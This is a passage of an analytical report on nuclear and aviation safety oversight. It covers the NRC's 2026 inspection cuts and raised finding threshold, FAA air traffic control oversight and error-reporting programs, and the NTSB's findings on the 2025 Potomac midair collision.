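In the mid-1990s, plant owners complained that the NRC's detailed standards distracted them from the most serious safety problems. Members of Congress who oversaw the agency then demanded more objective criteria, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). King (2026) writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the staff's proposal for the cuts, that the NRC's ratings at the time had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective.

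The new process began in April 2000 and covers seven areas of performance, which the NRC calls cornerstones. Four concern the reactor: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping safety systems ready, maintaining the barriers that contain radioactive material, and preparing for emergencies. The other three are radiation exposure of workers, radiation exposure of the public, and security.

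The NRC gets its information from performance indicators that plants report, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, and from inspections. Every plant receives a minimum amount of inspection each year, called the baseline inspection, however well it performs. In 2000 the baseline inspection took about 2,165 hours at each site.

An inspector who notices a possible problem asks whether the plant failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If so, the NRC calls the problem a performance deficiency, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains. If the NRC decides the deficiency is more than minor, it becomes a finding, which the NRC colors green, white, yellow or red according to how much it added to the risk of an accident. The NRC uses the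 same colors for indicators.

A plant whose results are all green receives only the baseline inspection. As worse results accumulate, the plant moves across a chart called the Action Matrix, and each step brings more inspection. Few plants move far; in the ratings for 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the best category and five were in the next, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC issued no yellow or red findings between 2023 and mid-2026.

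RadWaste Monitor's *NRC Issues White Finding at Diablo Canyon* (2017) describes a finding that the NRC issued on December 29, 2016. In May of that year, plant staff running a scheduled test discovered that one of a reactor's two emergency cooling systems did not work, and might not have worked since October 2014. The NRC concluded that PG&E had failed to maintain the system adequately, which made the fault a performance deficiency. The deficiency was clearly more than minor, because it had put a safety system out of action for up to 19 months. But the reactor still had its other cooling system, and the NRC rated the danger low to moderate, or white. The NRC finished its inspection in September, heard PG&E's side in November and issued the finding six weeks later. PG&E had already fixed the fault and changed its maintenance, but it still faced a follow-up inspection and possibly heavier oversight.

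PG&E objected that its own "relentless focus on safety" had led it to the problem. In January 2026 the NRC's commissioners moved some way towards that view, deciding that white findings a plant identifies itself would no longer count towards heavier oversight, although inspectors would still check the repair. The decision makes the incentive for self-reporting that La Porte and Thomas had found at Diablo Canyon part of the rules. It does less to reduce delays in finding faults. PG&E may deserve credit for running the test, but neither its staff nor the inspectors had noticed the fault in the months before.

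### What the NRC cut

On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved most of the staff's plan. King gives the yearly hours for a typical site.

| Inspection area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
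| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Part of the saving began in July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to make the minimum number of checks each procedure allows instead of the average number. The 2026 plan also abolished separate inspections of flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance and plant modifications, and moved their most important parts into other inspections. Several emergency preparedness inspections went from every year to every two years, and inspectors can now do one radiation inspection remotely. The staff also recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse.

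The NRC replaced eight of 11 security inspection procedures with two. It also runs mock attacks on plants to test their guards. After the current three-year cycle, plants will run these exercises themselves while the NRC watches, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*.

The commissioners changed the plan in two places. The staff had wanted to abolish the team that visits every two years to judge how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it, but with two members instead of four and a visit only every three years. They also made the main engineering inspection, which the staff had wanted every year, a three-yearly one. In their slides on the changes, Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, put the effect at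 35 hours a year added and about 117 removed. If nothing else changed, the cut was deeper than the 38 percent that the NRC (2026) announced:

1,245 + 35 − 117 = 1,163 hours a year

(2,018 − 1,163) ÷ 2,018 = 42 percent

Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors. King supports this because they see the plant every day, can respond quickly when something happens and may spot trouble early. Their routine checks will take 232 fewer hours a year, and they will spend some of that time on engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to handle. This keeps the residents busy but gives up some specialist expertise, and having inspectors on site was not enough at Davis-Besse. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, worried about overloading the residents and asked for more training, which the commissioners ordered. Aird (2026), in *Summary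 of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025.

### Why the NRC will record fewer small problems

The commissioners also raised the threshold for a finding. The old test relied on undefined phrases, such as "potential to lead to a more significant safety concern", according to the NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*. Inspectors therefore treated similar problems differently, and the gap between regions in the number of green findings peaked in 2013. Green was also too broad a category, since a calculation error that did not affect a piece of equipment could get the same color as a fault that disabled it.

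Since May 2026, a problem has generally needed to have an actual effect, such as shutting down the reactor or disabling safety equipment, to count as more than minor. If equipment has lost some of its safety margin but still works, the problem is usually minor. Inspectors can still record a large loss of margin or a recurring problem, but only if headquarters agrees. Plants must correct minor violations too, but the NRC does not routinely describe them in its public reports. Inspectors can instead list the plant's own paperwork on the more notable ones, so that later inspectors can check the repairs.

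The new test should be more consistent, but it gives less weight to warning signs. The small drawing error that once led the NRC to make Diablo Canyon check all its drawings would probably be rated minor today, unless it had disabled equipment.

### The case for the cuts

The staff compared the early years of the process with recent ones. All four of their main measures improved, though some are better evidence than others.

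| Measure | Improvement | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Accident precursors (events or faults that brought a plant closer to an accident) | Down about 60% from 2000 to 2024 | Numbers vary a good deal from year to year |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | About half as many a year since 2020 as in the first five years | A slight rise at the end of the period |
| Findings worse than green | About 70% fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014 | The NRC revised some security thresholds, and better equipment made the same failure less risky |
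| Indicators worse than green | 86% fewer a year in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 | Plants report the data |

Baseline hours fell by only about 7 percent over the same period. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* agreed with the staff that better performance "warrants a reduction in oversight". *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* called the comparison of hours somewhat misleading, because hours had climbed to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 before falling again.

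The NRC also argued that some inspections found little. In 2025 its 162 security inspections produced no findings above green, although it also reported two more-serious violations that it handled outside the color system. Over ten years, inspections of how plants solve problems produced 972 findings, more than any other procedure. Twelve were white, and none of those came from the visiting team that the staff wanted to abolish.

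The ADVANCE Act of 2024, meant to speed up nuclear development, required the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect plants. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, directed it to revise the process to "reduce unnecessary burdens" while still responding to credible risks. The staff's evidence of improvement may be sound, but they assembled it after the president had told them what direction the revision should take.

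### The objections

King acknowledges that inspectors may miss some hidden faults and recognize a plant's decline later. The official who signed for the NRC's Midwestern region did not concur with the proposal. A staff dissent about the new threshold is not public, but Crowell summarizes part of its argument, which is that raising the threshold and abolishing the problem-solving team at the same time would let small problems go unnoticed until they caused bigger ones. The commissioners decided to keep a smaller team, which partly addresses that objection.

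Their decision on engineering strengthened another part of it. In concluding that the combined changes were safe, the staff had listed an annual engineering inspection as the first safeguard. Crowell had opposed inspecting less often until the NRC had reviewed how the annual inspections worked. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* supported the three-year interval that Nieh, the chairman, had proposed. Nieh thought inspectors could sample engineering work during other inspections.

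Marzano questioned the idea that an inspection with few serious findings has little value. Engineering inspections are designed to find equipment that is close to failing, so most of their findings are minor. Security and emergency inspections may also find little because plants prepare for them. The manager at Diablo Canyon who tried to outdo the inspectors at finding problems would have left them less to report, but the inspections would still have served their purpose.

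Critics outside the agency were more worried about its independence. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN article from before the vote, Nilsen reports that former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane pointed to the Fukushima disaster, saying Japanese regulators had in effect let the plant's owner police itself beforehand. Stephen Burns, another former commissioner, was milder: "It's not that the reduction itself is evil, but you have to be careful." An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident but did expect inspectors to overlook more.

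The cuts may also be hard to reverse. The NRC says it could adjust the program again after a significant decline in safety, but it is training regional inspectors to work on licensing new reactors. GAO found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly to voluntary retirement. Crowell recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had blamed the NRC for concentrating on new plants and neglecting those already running.

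### Whether a good record justifies less inspection

When the NRC cut the number of resident inspectors at Diablo Canyon from two to one, people there attributed the change to the plant's good record. But a good record under close inspection doesn't show that less inspection would be enough, because the inspectors may have helped produce it. If inspection made no difference, the hours spent on it were wasted, though the record would look the same.

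Something other than inspection hours improved the plants after 2000, since the hours ended slightly lower than they began. King credits better maintenance, modifications that reduced risk and extra backup equipment. These changes are a better argument for the cuts than the plants' good record. If a plant has installed another source of backup power, a failed pump is less dangerous, whoever deserves the credit, and the equipment will still be there when the inspectors come less often. Good maintenance is less certain to last, because people have to keep doing it.

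The last 800 hours of inspection may do much less good than the first 800, and the NRC staff tried to remove the least useful hours. But they judged usefulness partly by the number of findings per hour, which misses any problem that a plant fixed because it expected an inspection. King concedes that nobody can work out from these trends exactly how many hours the NRC needs.

Amore and colleagues estimate that more experienced inspectors slightly improve a plant's training scores. This is some evidence that inspection matters, though it concerns the quality of inspectors rather than their hours. The pandemic provides less evidence. It disrupted inspections in 2020, and the number of problems the NRC found fell to a low point before rising again, while the number that became apparent by affecting equipment changed much less. Inspectors' findings therefore depend heavily on how much they inspect,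 and fewer findings after 2026 will not show that plants have improved.

Better evidence would come from measures that do not depend on the number of inspectors, or from deliberately checking what the lighter program misses.

| What to measure | If the lost hours were useful | If they were not |
|---|---|---|
| How long faults existed before anyone found them | Longer than before | No change |
| Equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns | More | No change |
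| What a full team under the old rules finds at randomly chosen plants | Serious problems that the lighter inspection missed | Little of importance |

The cleanest test would have been to cut inspections at half the plants, chosen at random, and compare the two groups. Even that would be slow if it relied on counting accident precursors. Suppose the whole fleet has ten a year, and lighter inspection raises the rate by half. The plants with full inspection would average 5 a year and the others 7.5. After eight years the expected gap would be 20, twice the typical chance variation of 10 (the square root of the 100 precursors expected in total). After two and a half years the gap would be about 6, roughly what chance alone could produce.

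The NRC changed the program at every plant at once, so it will have no such comparison. It plans to review the effects by December 2028, about two and a half years after the new inspections were due to start. Crowell had asked the staff to identify, by the end of 2026, signs that would show the changes were doing harm. The commissioners' decision orders reviews but names no such signs. In September 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked for much the same information, including what would make the NRC restore a requirement it had removed, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

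### Early figures and later changes

The number of findings was already falling before the new baseline program was due to start on July 1, 2026. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) counts 489 findings in 2024, 299 in 2025 and 122 in the first half of 2026. Inspectors had been making fewer checks since July 2025, a government shutdown prevented them from finishing some of their work late that year, and the higher threshold for findings took effect in the spring of 2026. The figures are therefore almost no evidence of whether plants became safer.

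The NRC planned to review the performance indicators next. It has also proposed a wider overhaul of its rules on licensing and overseeing reactors, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The staff can now make most further changes to the oversight process without a vote, unless a majority of commissioners decides to take up a change. The staff are working out how to inspect the next generation of reactors, which may not have resident inspectors.

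## Air traffic control, where one agency is both operator and overseer

The FAA employs most American air traffic controllers, maintains the radar and decides how far apart aircraft must stay. No outside agency licenses and inspects this work the way the NRC licenses and inspects nuclear plants, and until 2005 the FAA had no separate office with formal authority to oversee it. Yet by the 1980s the system was safe enough for the Berkeley researchers to choose it as one of their first cases. Either it did not need a regulator like the NRC, or other people and machines were doing the regulator's job.

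### What the Berkeley researchers wrote

La Porte (1988) reports in *The United States Air Traffic System* that controllers handled aircraft 73 million times in 1980 without a mid-air collision. Their basic task is to prevent a loss of separation, which happens when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. At high altitude the minimum was 5 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Near airports the horizontal minimum could be 3 miles.

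La Porte and Paula Consolini's 1991 article, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, describes how controllers cope with heavy traffic. In quiet periods, a control room runs by rank and written procedure. When traffic builds up, colleagues gather around the controller with the hardest job, watch the screen for conflicts and offer suggestions, and supervisors help more than they command. In *Systems Management* (1997), the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body separate from the nuclear regulator, summarizes the finding that whoever has the skills the situation demands leads temporarily, and the formal hierarchy returns when the rush is over.

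A busy controller therefore gets something like continuous inspection. The colleagues watching know the job, see the same screen and can point out a mistake before two aircraft get close. Diablo Canyon's resident inspectors could not have watched a whole plant that way. But colleagues share habits, and may not notice a risk they have all got used to.

The researchers wrote very little about how the FAA oversaw air traffic control. La Porte and Consolini were interested in how authority moves within an organization. La Porte's 1988 history ends in 1980 and explains the FAA's regulatory role mainly in two endnotes. That role covered aircraft and pilots, not controllers, and took about a fifth of the agency's staff and money. When La Porte and Thomas mention the FAA as a regulator, they mean the division that certifies aircraft.

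Part of the reason is what the team chose to study. *Organizing for Reliability*, which includes a later account of the project, describes the project's cases as "subunits of organizations". O'Neil (2011), in *High Reliability Systems and the Provision of a Critical Transportation Service*, points out that most such research looked at air traffic control apart from the larger organizations around it. The Berkeley work therefore provides no evidence on whether FAA oversight made controllers more reliable.

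La Porte notes that members of Congress fly constantly between Washington and their home states, so they see the system's performance for themselves, and they also control its budget. After Senator Bronson Cutting died in a crash in 1935, Congress sped up the modernization of navigation equipment. In 1956 two airliners left their usual routes to show passengers the Grand Canyon and collided, killing 128 people. The government then brought much more high-altitude traffic under controllers' direction. Up to 1980, Congress had never cut the FAA's request for money to run air traffic control.

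This kind of oversight brings money and attention, but usually after people have died. La Porte describes a repeated pattern of alarm and complacency. Between crashes, the arguments over safety were mostly among groups with a stake in the outcome. Pilots' and controllers' associations wanted more investment, while airline managers and budget officials worried about paying too much for it. The controllers' union grew out of the 1960s, when traffic rose, staffing barely did, and the margin for error shrank. In 1981 its members went on strike and the government fired 11,400 of them, removing many of the system's most experienced workers and critics.

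### How errors come to light

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to measure safety by. Air traffic control can count how often radar shows two aircraft closer together than the minimum distance, which happens much more often.

In the 1980s the FAA installed software that raised an alert whenever two aircraft lost separation. Controllers called it the snitch. The alerts came whether or not anyone was willing to admit a mistake, and managers could follow up each one in detail. According to the National Research Council, every facility records enough data, including what controllers say over the radio, to reconstruct an incident.

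But for many years, only the FAA's en route centers, which handle traffic between airports, had this software. Towers and approach control rooms relied on people to report errors. Aircraft can also be at risk without breaking any rule about distance. A pilot who agrees to stay clear of another aircraft by sight can legally fly much closer to it than radar rules would permit. An Army helicopter crew had agreed to stay clear by sight before the 2025 collision near Washington.

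Penalties gave controllers a reason not to report their errors. La Porte writes that a controller who had three moderate losses of separation in a whole career lost the job. The Berkeley group also believed that high-reliability organizations reward people for reporting mistakes, including their own, but this penalty gave a controller with two errors on record a strong reason to keep quiet about a third. In 1997 the National Research Council was still advising the FAA's safety office to present error reporting as an achievement and to reward it, which suggests that controllers did not already see it that way.

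Since 1976, people who do not trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes have been able to send them to NASA instead. The arrangement followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what a controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to use it because the same agency could suspend their licenses.

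NASA has no power to punish anyone. It removes names from the reports before analyzing them, and the FAA agrees not to penalize people who promptly report an unintentional violation, except after an accident or a crime. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and passengers can all submit reports. But the reports are hard to check once the names are gone, and because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use them to work out how common a problem is.

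The NTSB, which has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, investigates accidents. It can criticize the FAA as freely as it criticizes an airline, but it cannot order the FAA to do anything, so its influence depends on evidence, publicity and Congress.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, known for her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, observed controllers at four facilities in New England in 2000 and 2001. In *Dead Reckoning* (2021) she describes people who had absorbed the rules so thoroughly that they noticed small departures from them at once. They had more trouble with decisions made far away by Congress, the airlines and FAA headquarters, which all wanted more traffic handled at lower cost. The resulting equipment and procedures did not always suit the work, so controllers improvised ways to make them fit. On Vaughan's account, much of the system's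 resilience came from these repairs. An agency that counts only losses of separation will not learn how much controllers improvised to prevent them.

### How much of the safety lies in the design

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, most of them engineers, offered a simpler explanation. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, so that one mistake does not immediately set off another. The designers divided the airspace into sectors that barely affect one another, limited how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next, and reserved separate airspace for different kinds of flying. Most importantly, they kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller usually has time to correct an error. If the controller does not correct it, cockpit alarms give some protection.

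If this is right, the Berkeley researchers credited people for reliability that came from the system's design. They had presented air traffic control as evidence against Perrow's theory, but that theory concerns tightly coupled systems, so a loosely coupled system with few accidents does not contradict it. Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow, quoting his admission that he may have partly inferred how tightly coupled a system was from how rarely it failed.

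La Porte had conceded some of this two decades earlier. His 1988 paper describes air traffic control as less tightly tied to its surroundings than railways, telephones or power grids. But it also contains the makings of a reply, because it shows that the margins are under constant pressure. Managers try to "pack the system" by bringing aircraft as close to the legal minimum as they can. The minimum itself has also shrunk. Around 1940, controllers kept aircraft at least 10 minutes or 10 miles apart. Suppose that two propeller planes are flying straight at each other at 200 miles an hour, and that two jets are doing the same at 6.5 miles a minute:

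10 miles ÷ 400 miles an hour = 90 seconds

5 miles ÷ 13 miles a minute = 23 seconds

Radar made the smaller distance workable because controllers no longer had to estimate an aircraft's position from its last report. The comparison is also a worst case, because controllers try to keep aircraft from ever flying toward each other at the same altitude. Still, controllers can't be careless with a 23-second margin, and they have to preserve it thousands of times a day at an agency with good commercial reasons for wanting it smaller.

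So the design and the people probably both matter to reliability, and Leveson and colleagues say that loose coupling reduces efficiency. If their argument is right and the margins produce much of the reliability, the most important thing an overseer can control is who is allowed to reduce those margins.

### An overseer inside the same agency

In 1997 a national commission recommended that safety policy for air traffic control be set by a different part of the FAA from the one that runs it. In 2001 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, told its member states to have formal safety management for air traffic services by November 2003. That month the FAA put its controllers, technicians and equipment into a new Air Traffic Organization, meant to run more like a business. In 2005 the FAA gave a separate office the power to set safety policy for air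 traffic control.

This sharpened an old conflict between safety and the FAA's other goals. In 1997 the National Research Council had noticed that although the FAA put safety first, its published goals did not explain how to make trade-offs when goals conflicted. The new organization's mission was to increase capacity and efficiency. The FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Oversight* (2005), an order signed by the agency's head, gives that mission as the reason for creating the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, which would put matching emphasis on safety.

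The Air Traffic Organization must get the service's approval before it changes the minimum distances between aircraft, grants exceptions to them, or introduces measures to control a high-risk hazard. It can make less important changes without approval and notify the service afterwards. The service may look at any record it thinks useful. If it finds a significant unsafe condition, it can issue a warning notice and then a directive to change or stop the practice, though in an emergency it can issue the directive without a warning.

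The FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Oversight* (2024), a revision of the order, strengthened the service's position. The service's director now reports directly to the head of the FAA as well as to the official in charge of aviation safety. The service also reviews the Air Traffic Organization's draft replies to the NTSB and other outside investigators, which makes it harder for the operator to dismiss their recommendations without another part of the agency noticing.

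On paper the service has some of the powers the NRC had at Diablo Canyon, but it uses them in a very different setting.

| | NRC at Diablo Canyon, 1989 | Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Resident inspectors at the plant | Mainly audits, with inspections when it chooses |
| Access to records | Open | Open |
| Strongest action | Fines and shutdown | A directive to change or stop a practice |
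| Who loses money from delay | The plant's owner | Mostly airlines and passengers |
| Highest authority | Commissioners who do not run plants | The head of the FAA, who also runs air traffic control |

The most important difference may be who pays for delay, since the cost of delay gave Diablo Canyon's resident inspectors much of their influence. If the oversight service stops a procedure, the Air Traffic Organization faces angry airlines but does not lose revenue in the same way. The airlines may then direct their complaints at the overseer. A fine would also do little, since it would only move public money from one part of the government to another.

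The service also took over a system that was already running, which the FAA accepted as the baseline in March 2005. From then on, the Air Traffic Organization had to apply formal safety management to every change and to any detected high-risk hazard. This was a sensible start, because nobody could have reassessed every route and procedure in the country at once. But a dangerous arrangement from before 2005 could escape this scrutiny as long as nobody changed it or recognized the danger.

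Some critics think that no office inside the FAA can be independent enough to oversee the agency's own air traffic control. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favors a smaller role for government, notes in *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict* that the FAA is the only agency in the Department of Transportation that both runs and regulates a form of transport. The Federal Railroad Administration, for example, regulates railways but does not dispatch trains. Canada separated the two jobs in 1996, when it transferred air traffic control to a private nonprofit company and kept safety regulation in the government.

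Separating the overseer from the operator would remove the conflict at the top, where one person now answers for both delays and safety. It would not by itself supply inspectors who know what to look for. The NRC was separate from Davis-Besse's owner and still shared its mistaken belief about boric acid. An overseer in the same agency can get operating data without a legal fight and may more easily recruit former controllers.

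### Protection for controllers who report mistakes

Having an overseer did not stop managers from hiding errors. In 2008 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that managers at the approach control facility for Dallas–Fort Worth had deliberately misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, either blaming pilots for controllers' mistakes or recording that nothing improper had happened. Whistleblowers exposed the practice, although the oversight service existed throughout that period.

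The same year, the FAA began to introduce the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, which lets controllers report their own unintentional mistakes without being disciplined. A committee with one seat each for the Air Traffic Organization, the oversight service and the controllers' union reviews each report. The overseer therefore learns about problems directly from the people who had them, and helps decide who deserves protection. Controllers can report problems that a manager might have preferred to leave out, whereas at Diablo Canyon managers decided what to tell the NRC. Technicians have a similar program with their own union.

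Controllers filed tens of thousands of reports in the program's first few years, far more than investigators could have gathered by themselves, but the volume does not prove that the system is safer. The inspector general's 2012 audit, *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight, Accountability, and Transparency*, found that the rules protecting controllers' identities also kept the FAA from confirming much of what they reported, which made the data less useful for finding trends. The FAA also had no formal way to check whether the committees were applying the rules properly. The auditors warned that the program could come to look like an amnesty, with committees accepting reports that did not qualify.

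It is also hard to tell whether controllers are making more errors or reporting them more honestly. Officially recorded controller errors rose 53 percent, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The FAA attributed much of the increase to better reporting. But the inspector general pointed out that errors had also risen 39 percent at the en route centers, where software had been catching them for years whether or not anyone reported them. Some of the increase was therefore probably real.

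## The 2025 collision near Washington: warnings that the oversight system did not act on

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank. The controller had asked the jet's crew to switch from the main runway to runway 33, a secondary runway whose approach crosses that path, and the jet was turning toward it. The controller, who was handling both helicopters and airplanes, pointed out the jet to the helicopter's crew. Their instructor pilot replied that they had it in sight and would keep clear, but they were probably looking at another aircraft's lights.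 A later instruction to pass behind the jet did not reach them because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the route's 200-foot limit, and the helicopter's altimeter was probably reading about 100 feet too low.

A helicopter that kept to the altitude limit over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path to runway 33. The FAA had drawn the helicopter routes to organize traffic, not to keep helicopters away from airplanes, although some Army pilots assumed they did both. Controllers relied on pilots to stay clear of each other by sight. When pilots could not do this, controllers had to keep the aircraft 1.5 miles apart or 500 feet apart vertically, which would have meant holding helicopters back and sending some airliners around for a second attempt at landing.

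### Warnings from the control tower

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet came within 200 feet of each other in the area of the 2025 collision, and the jet had to abandon its landing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Controllers in the airport's tower then formed a working group on helicopters, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over an interstate highway and away from the approach to runway 33.

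The proposal went to the tower's manager. One group member told investigators that, as far as the member knew, no action or formal reply followed. The group raised the idea again in later years, and another member recalled hearing that the route had to stay because of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not obtain any written record of the requests or the answers, so it is unclear who rejected the idea or how seriously anyone considered it.

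The FAA's own rules should have given it another chance to notice the problem. They required a regional director, who could also approve route changes, to review each helicopter chart every year. The FAA could not produce a record of any such review for Washington.

In 2022 the working group made a more modest request, asking the FAA to mark three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office received the request in 2023, together with changes to helicopter zones that were meant to reduce noise. It made the zone changes but rejected the hotspots, saying that the term applied to hazards on the ground.

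Others had warned about the amount of traffic. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, reproduces the board's full analysis. In 2023 staff at Potomac, the facility that directs aircraft toward the airport, asked the FAA to accept fewer arrivals an hour. Potomac's manager told investigators that the request never went to higher levels because it was "too political". Potomac had agreed to space arrivals four miles apart, but about 40 percent of the time it spaced them closer. Tower controllers made up for this by sending some jets to runway 33, as a controller did on the night of the collision. For at least ten years Potomac had had software that could have spaced the arrivals better, and its controllers had trained on it, but the FAA had never switched it on.

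A quality specialist who worked at the tower from 2018 to early 2022 said she repeatedly told managers about the misuse of visual separation, suffered retaliation and eventually left. Visiting compliance teams found that controllers did not always tell airplane and helicopter pilots about each other's aircraft. In November 2024, one team heard a controller tell airline crews that helicopter pilots had them in sight before those pilots had said so. The NTSB concluded that the Air Traffic Organization failed to recognize such lapses as signs that controllers were struggling to handle the traffic.

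### What the records contained

The FAA also had years of reports and radar data on helicopters and airplanes near the airport. Investigators gathered the figures below after the collision. The "shared database" combines data from the FAA, airlines and others.

| Record | Period | Encounters between airplanes and helicopters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Feb. 2020–Oct. 2024 | 85 | Airlines, shared database |
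| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan. 2011–Aug. 2023 | 26 | Air Traffic Organization, shared database |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar. 2013–Mar. 2024 | 90 | Air Traffic Organization, shared database |
| Cockpit alarms telling airline pilots to climb or descend | 2021–2024 | 78 | Airlines, shared database |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct. 2021–Dec. 2024 | 15,214 | Air Traffic Organization, shared database |
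| Radar: within 500 feet, Routes 1 and 4 only | Jan. 2018–Feb. 2025 | 348 | Air Traffic Organization |

The 15,214 encounters averaged about 13 a day. Many were probably harmless, since the aircraft could be almost a mile apart and the pilots had often agreed to keep clear by sight. The 348 are harder to dismiss, because the FAA's definition of a near midair collision covers aircraft that come within 500 feet of each other and might collide.

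Before the accident, nobody at the FAA routinely added up these encounters. The agency used the radar system behind the last row mainly to study efficiency. The 90 mandatory written reports were easy to miss because they were scattered among the 172,518 that controllers had filed about the area.

A separate automated system picked out risky encounters from radar data and sent them to reviewers. It flagged 874 encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and under visual separation a helicopter could pass very close to a jet without breaking one. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had seen it, a violation that radar could not detect.

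The rate of cockpit collision alarms was misleading. Alarms sounded 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which ranked the airport 114th out of 257. But the system does not instruct pilots of a descending aircraft to climb or descend when they are less than 900 feet above the ground, because it would produce too many false alarms there. The rate therefore left out the part of the approach where jets and helicopters were closest together, a weakness it shared with the leakage limit at Davis-Besse.

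A senior official in the Air Traffic Organization testified that its analyses had not identified the airport as unusually risky. Those analyses combined all the traffic at each airport and did not separate out helicopters.

Organizations outside the FAA had even less information. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could see alarms from its own flights, usually months later, but not the FAA's radar data. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes, take part in the shared database or ask for the FAA's data. Its pilots had filed no reports of near misses around Washington. Yet in 13 months of FAA radar data, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 by the airport went above the altitude limit at some point. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an alarm in a jet, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

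In 2022, FAA controllers at the tower studied the encounters that the automated system flagged and used them to choose their three hotspots, which included the place where the collision would happen. Hindsight therefore cannot fully explain why the warnings look clear now, although it does make the important figures easier to pick out. There were 15,214 encounters during some 944,000 airline takeoffs and landings, and only 85 of them brought the aircraft within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically.

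### What the investigators found about the Air Traffic Organization

The board concluded that the Air Traffic Organization had known of the danger and missed several chances to deal with it. Its formal risk management process did not reliably include the airlines, the Army or other helicopter operators. Tower supervisors had a list of factors to consider when deciding whether one controller could handle both helicopters and airplanes, but no guidance on how to weigh them. The tower had also stopped requiring supervisors to write down their reasons. On the night of the collision, the tower had enough staff to split the job between two people.

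Investigators also found that some employees were afraid to speak. Some would talk to the NTSB only because they had retired or were about to. At the board's hearing, officials had to separate managers from their subordinates because they were concerned that the managers' presence was influencing the answers. The FAA repeatedly failed to give the NTSB information that the board had requested. According to Homendy, the board concluded that managers' conduct had eroded the organization's safety culture.

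The evidence on this point is mixed. Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable using the voluntary reporting program and raising problems with local managers. The tower's operations manager called its safety culture "robust" but also testified that controllers were used to "pushing the line" to keep traffic moving. Controllers seem to have been better able to report a danger than to get anyone above them to decide what to do about it.

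### Who could have forced a change

The board did not blame the FAA's own Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service in any of the 74 findings it approved in January 2026, or name the service in any of its 50 recommendations. The board's analysis describes the service's mandate but does not assess how well the service carried it out.

That does not clear the service of responsibility, because it helped review controllers' voluntary reports and had the power to order a change. It was also part of the branch of the FAA that oversees the shared database.

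The route's age may help explain why the service did not intervene. The FAA first published the helicopter chart in 1986, after the NTSB recommended one, and made no major changes to the routes' layout before the accident. Route 4 was therefore probably part of the 2005 baseline, and the Air Traffic Organization did not need the service's approval to leave it where it was.

Several other bodies could have found out about the danger or done something about it.

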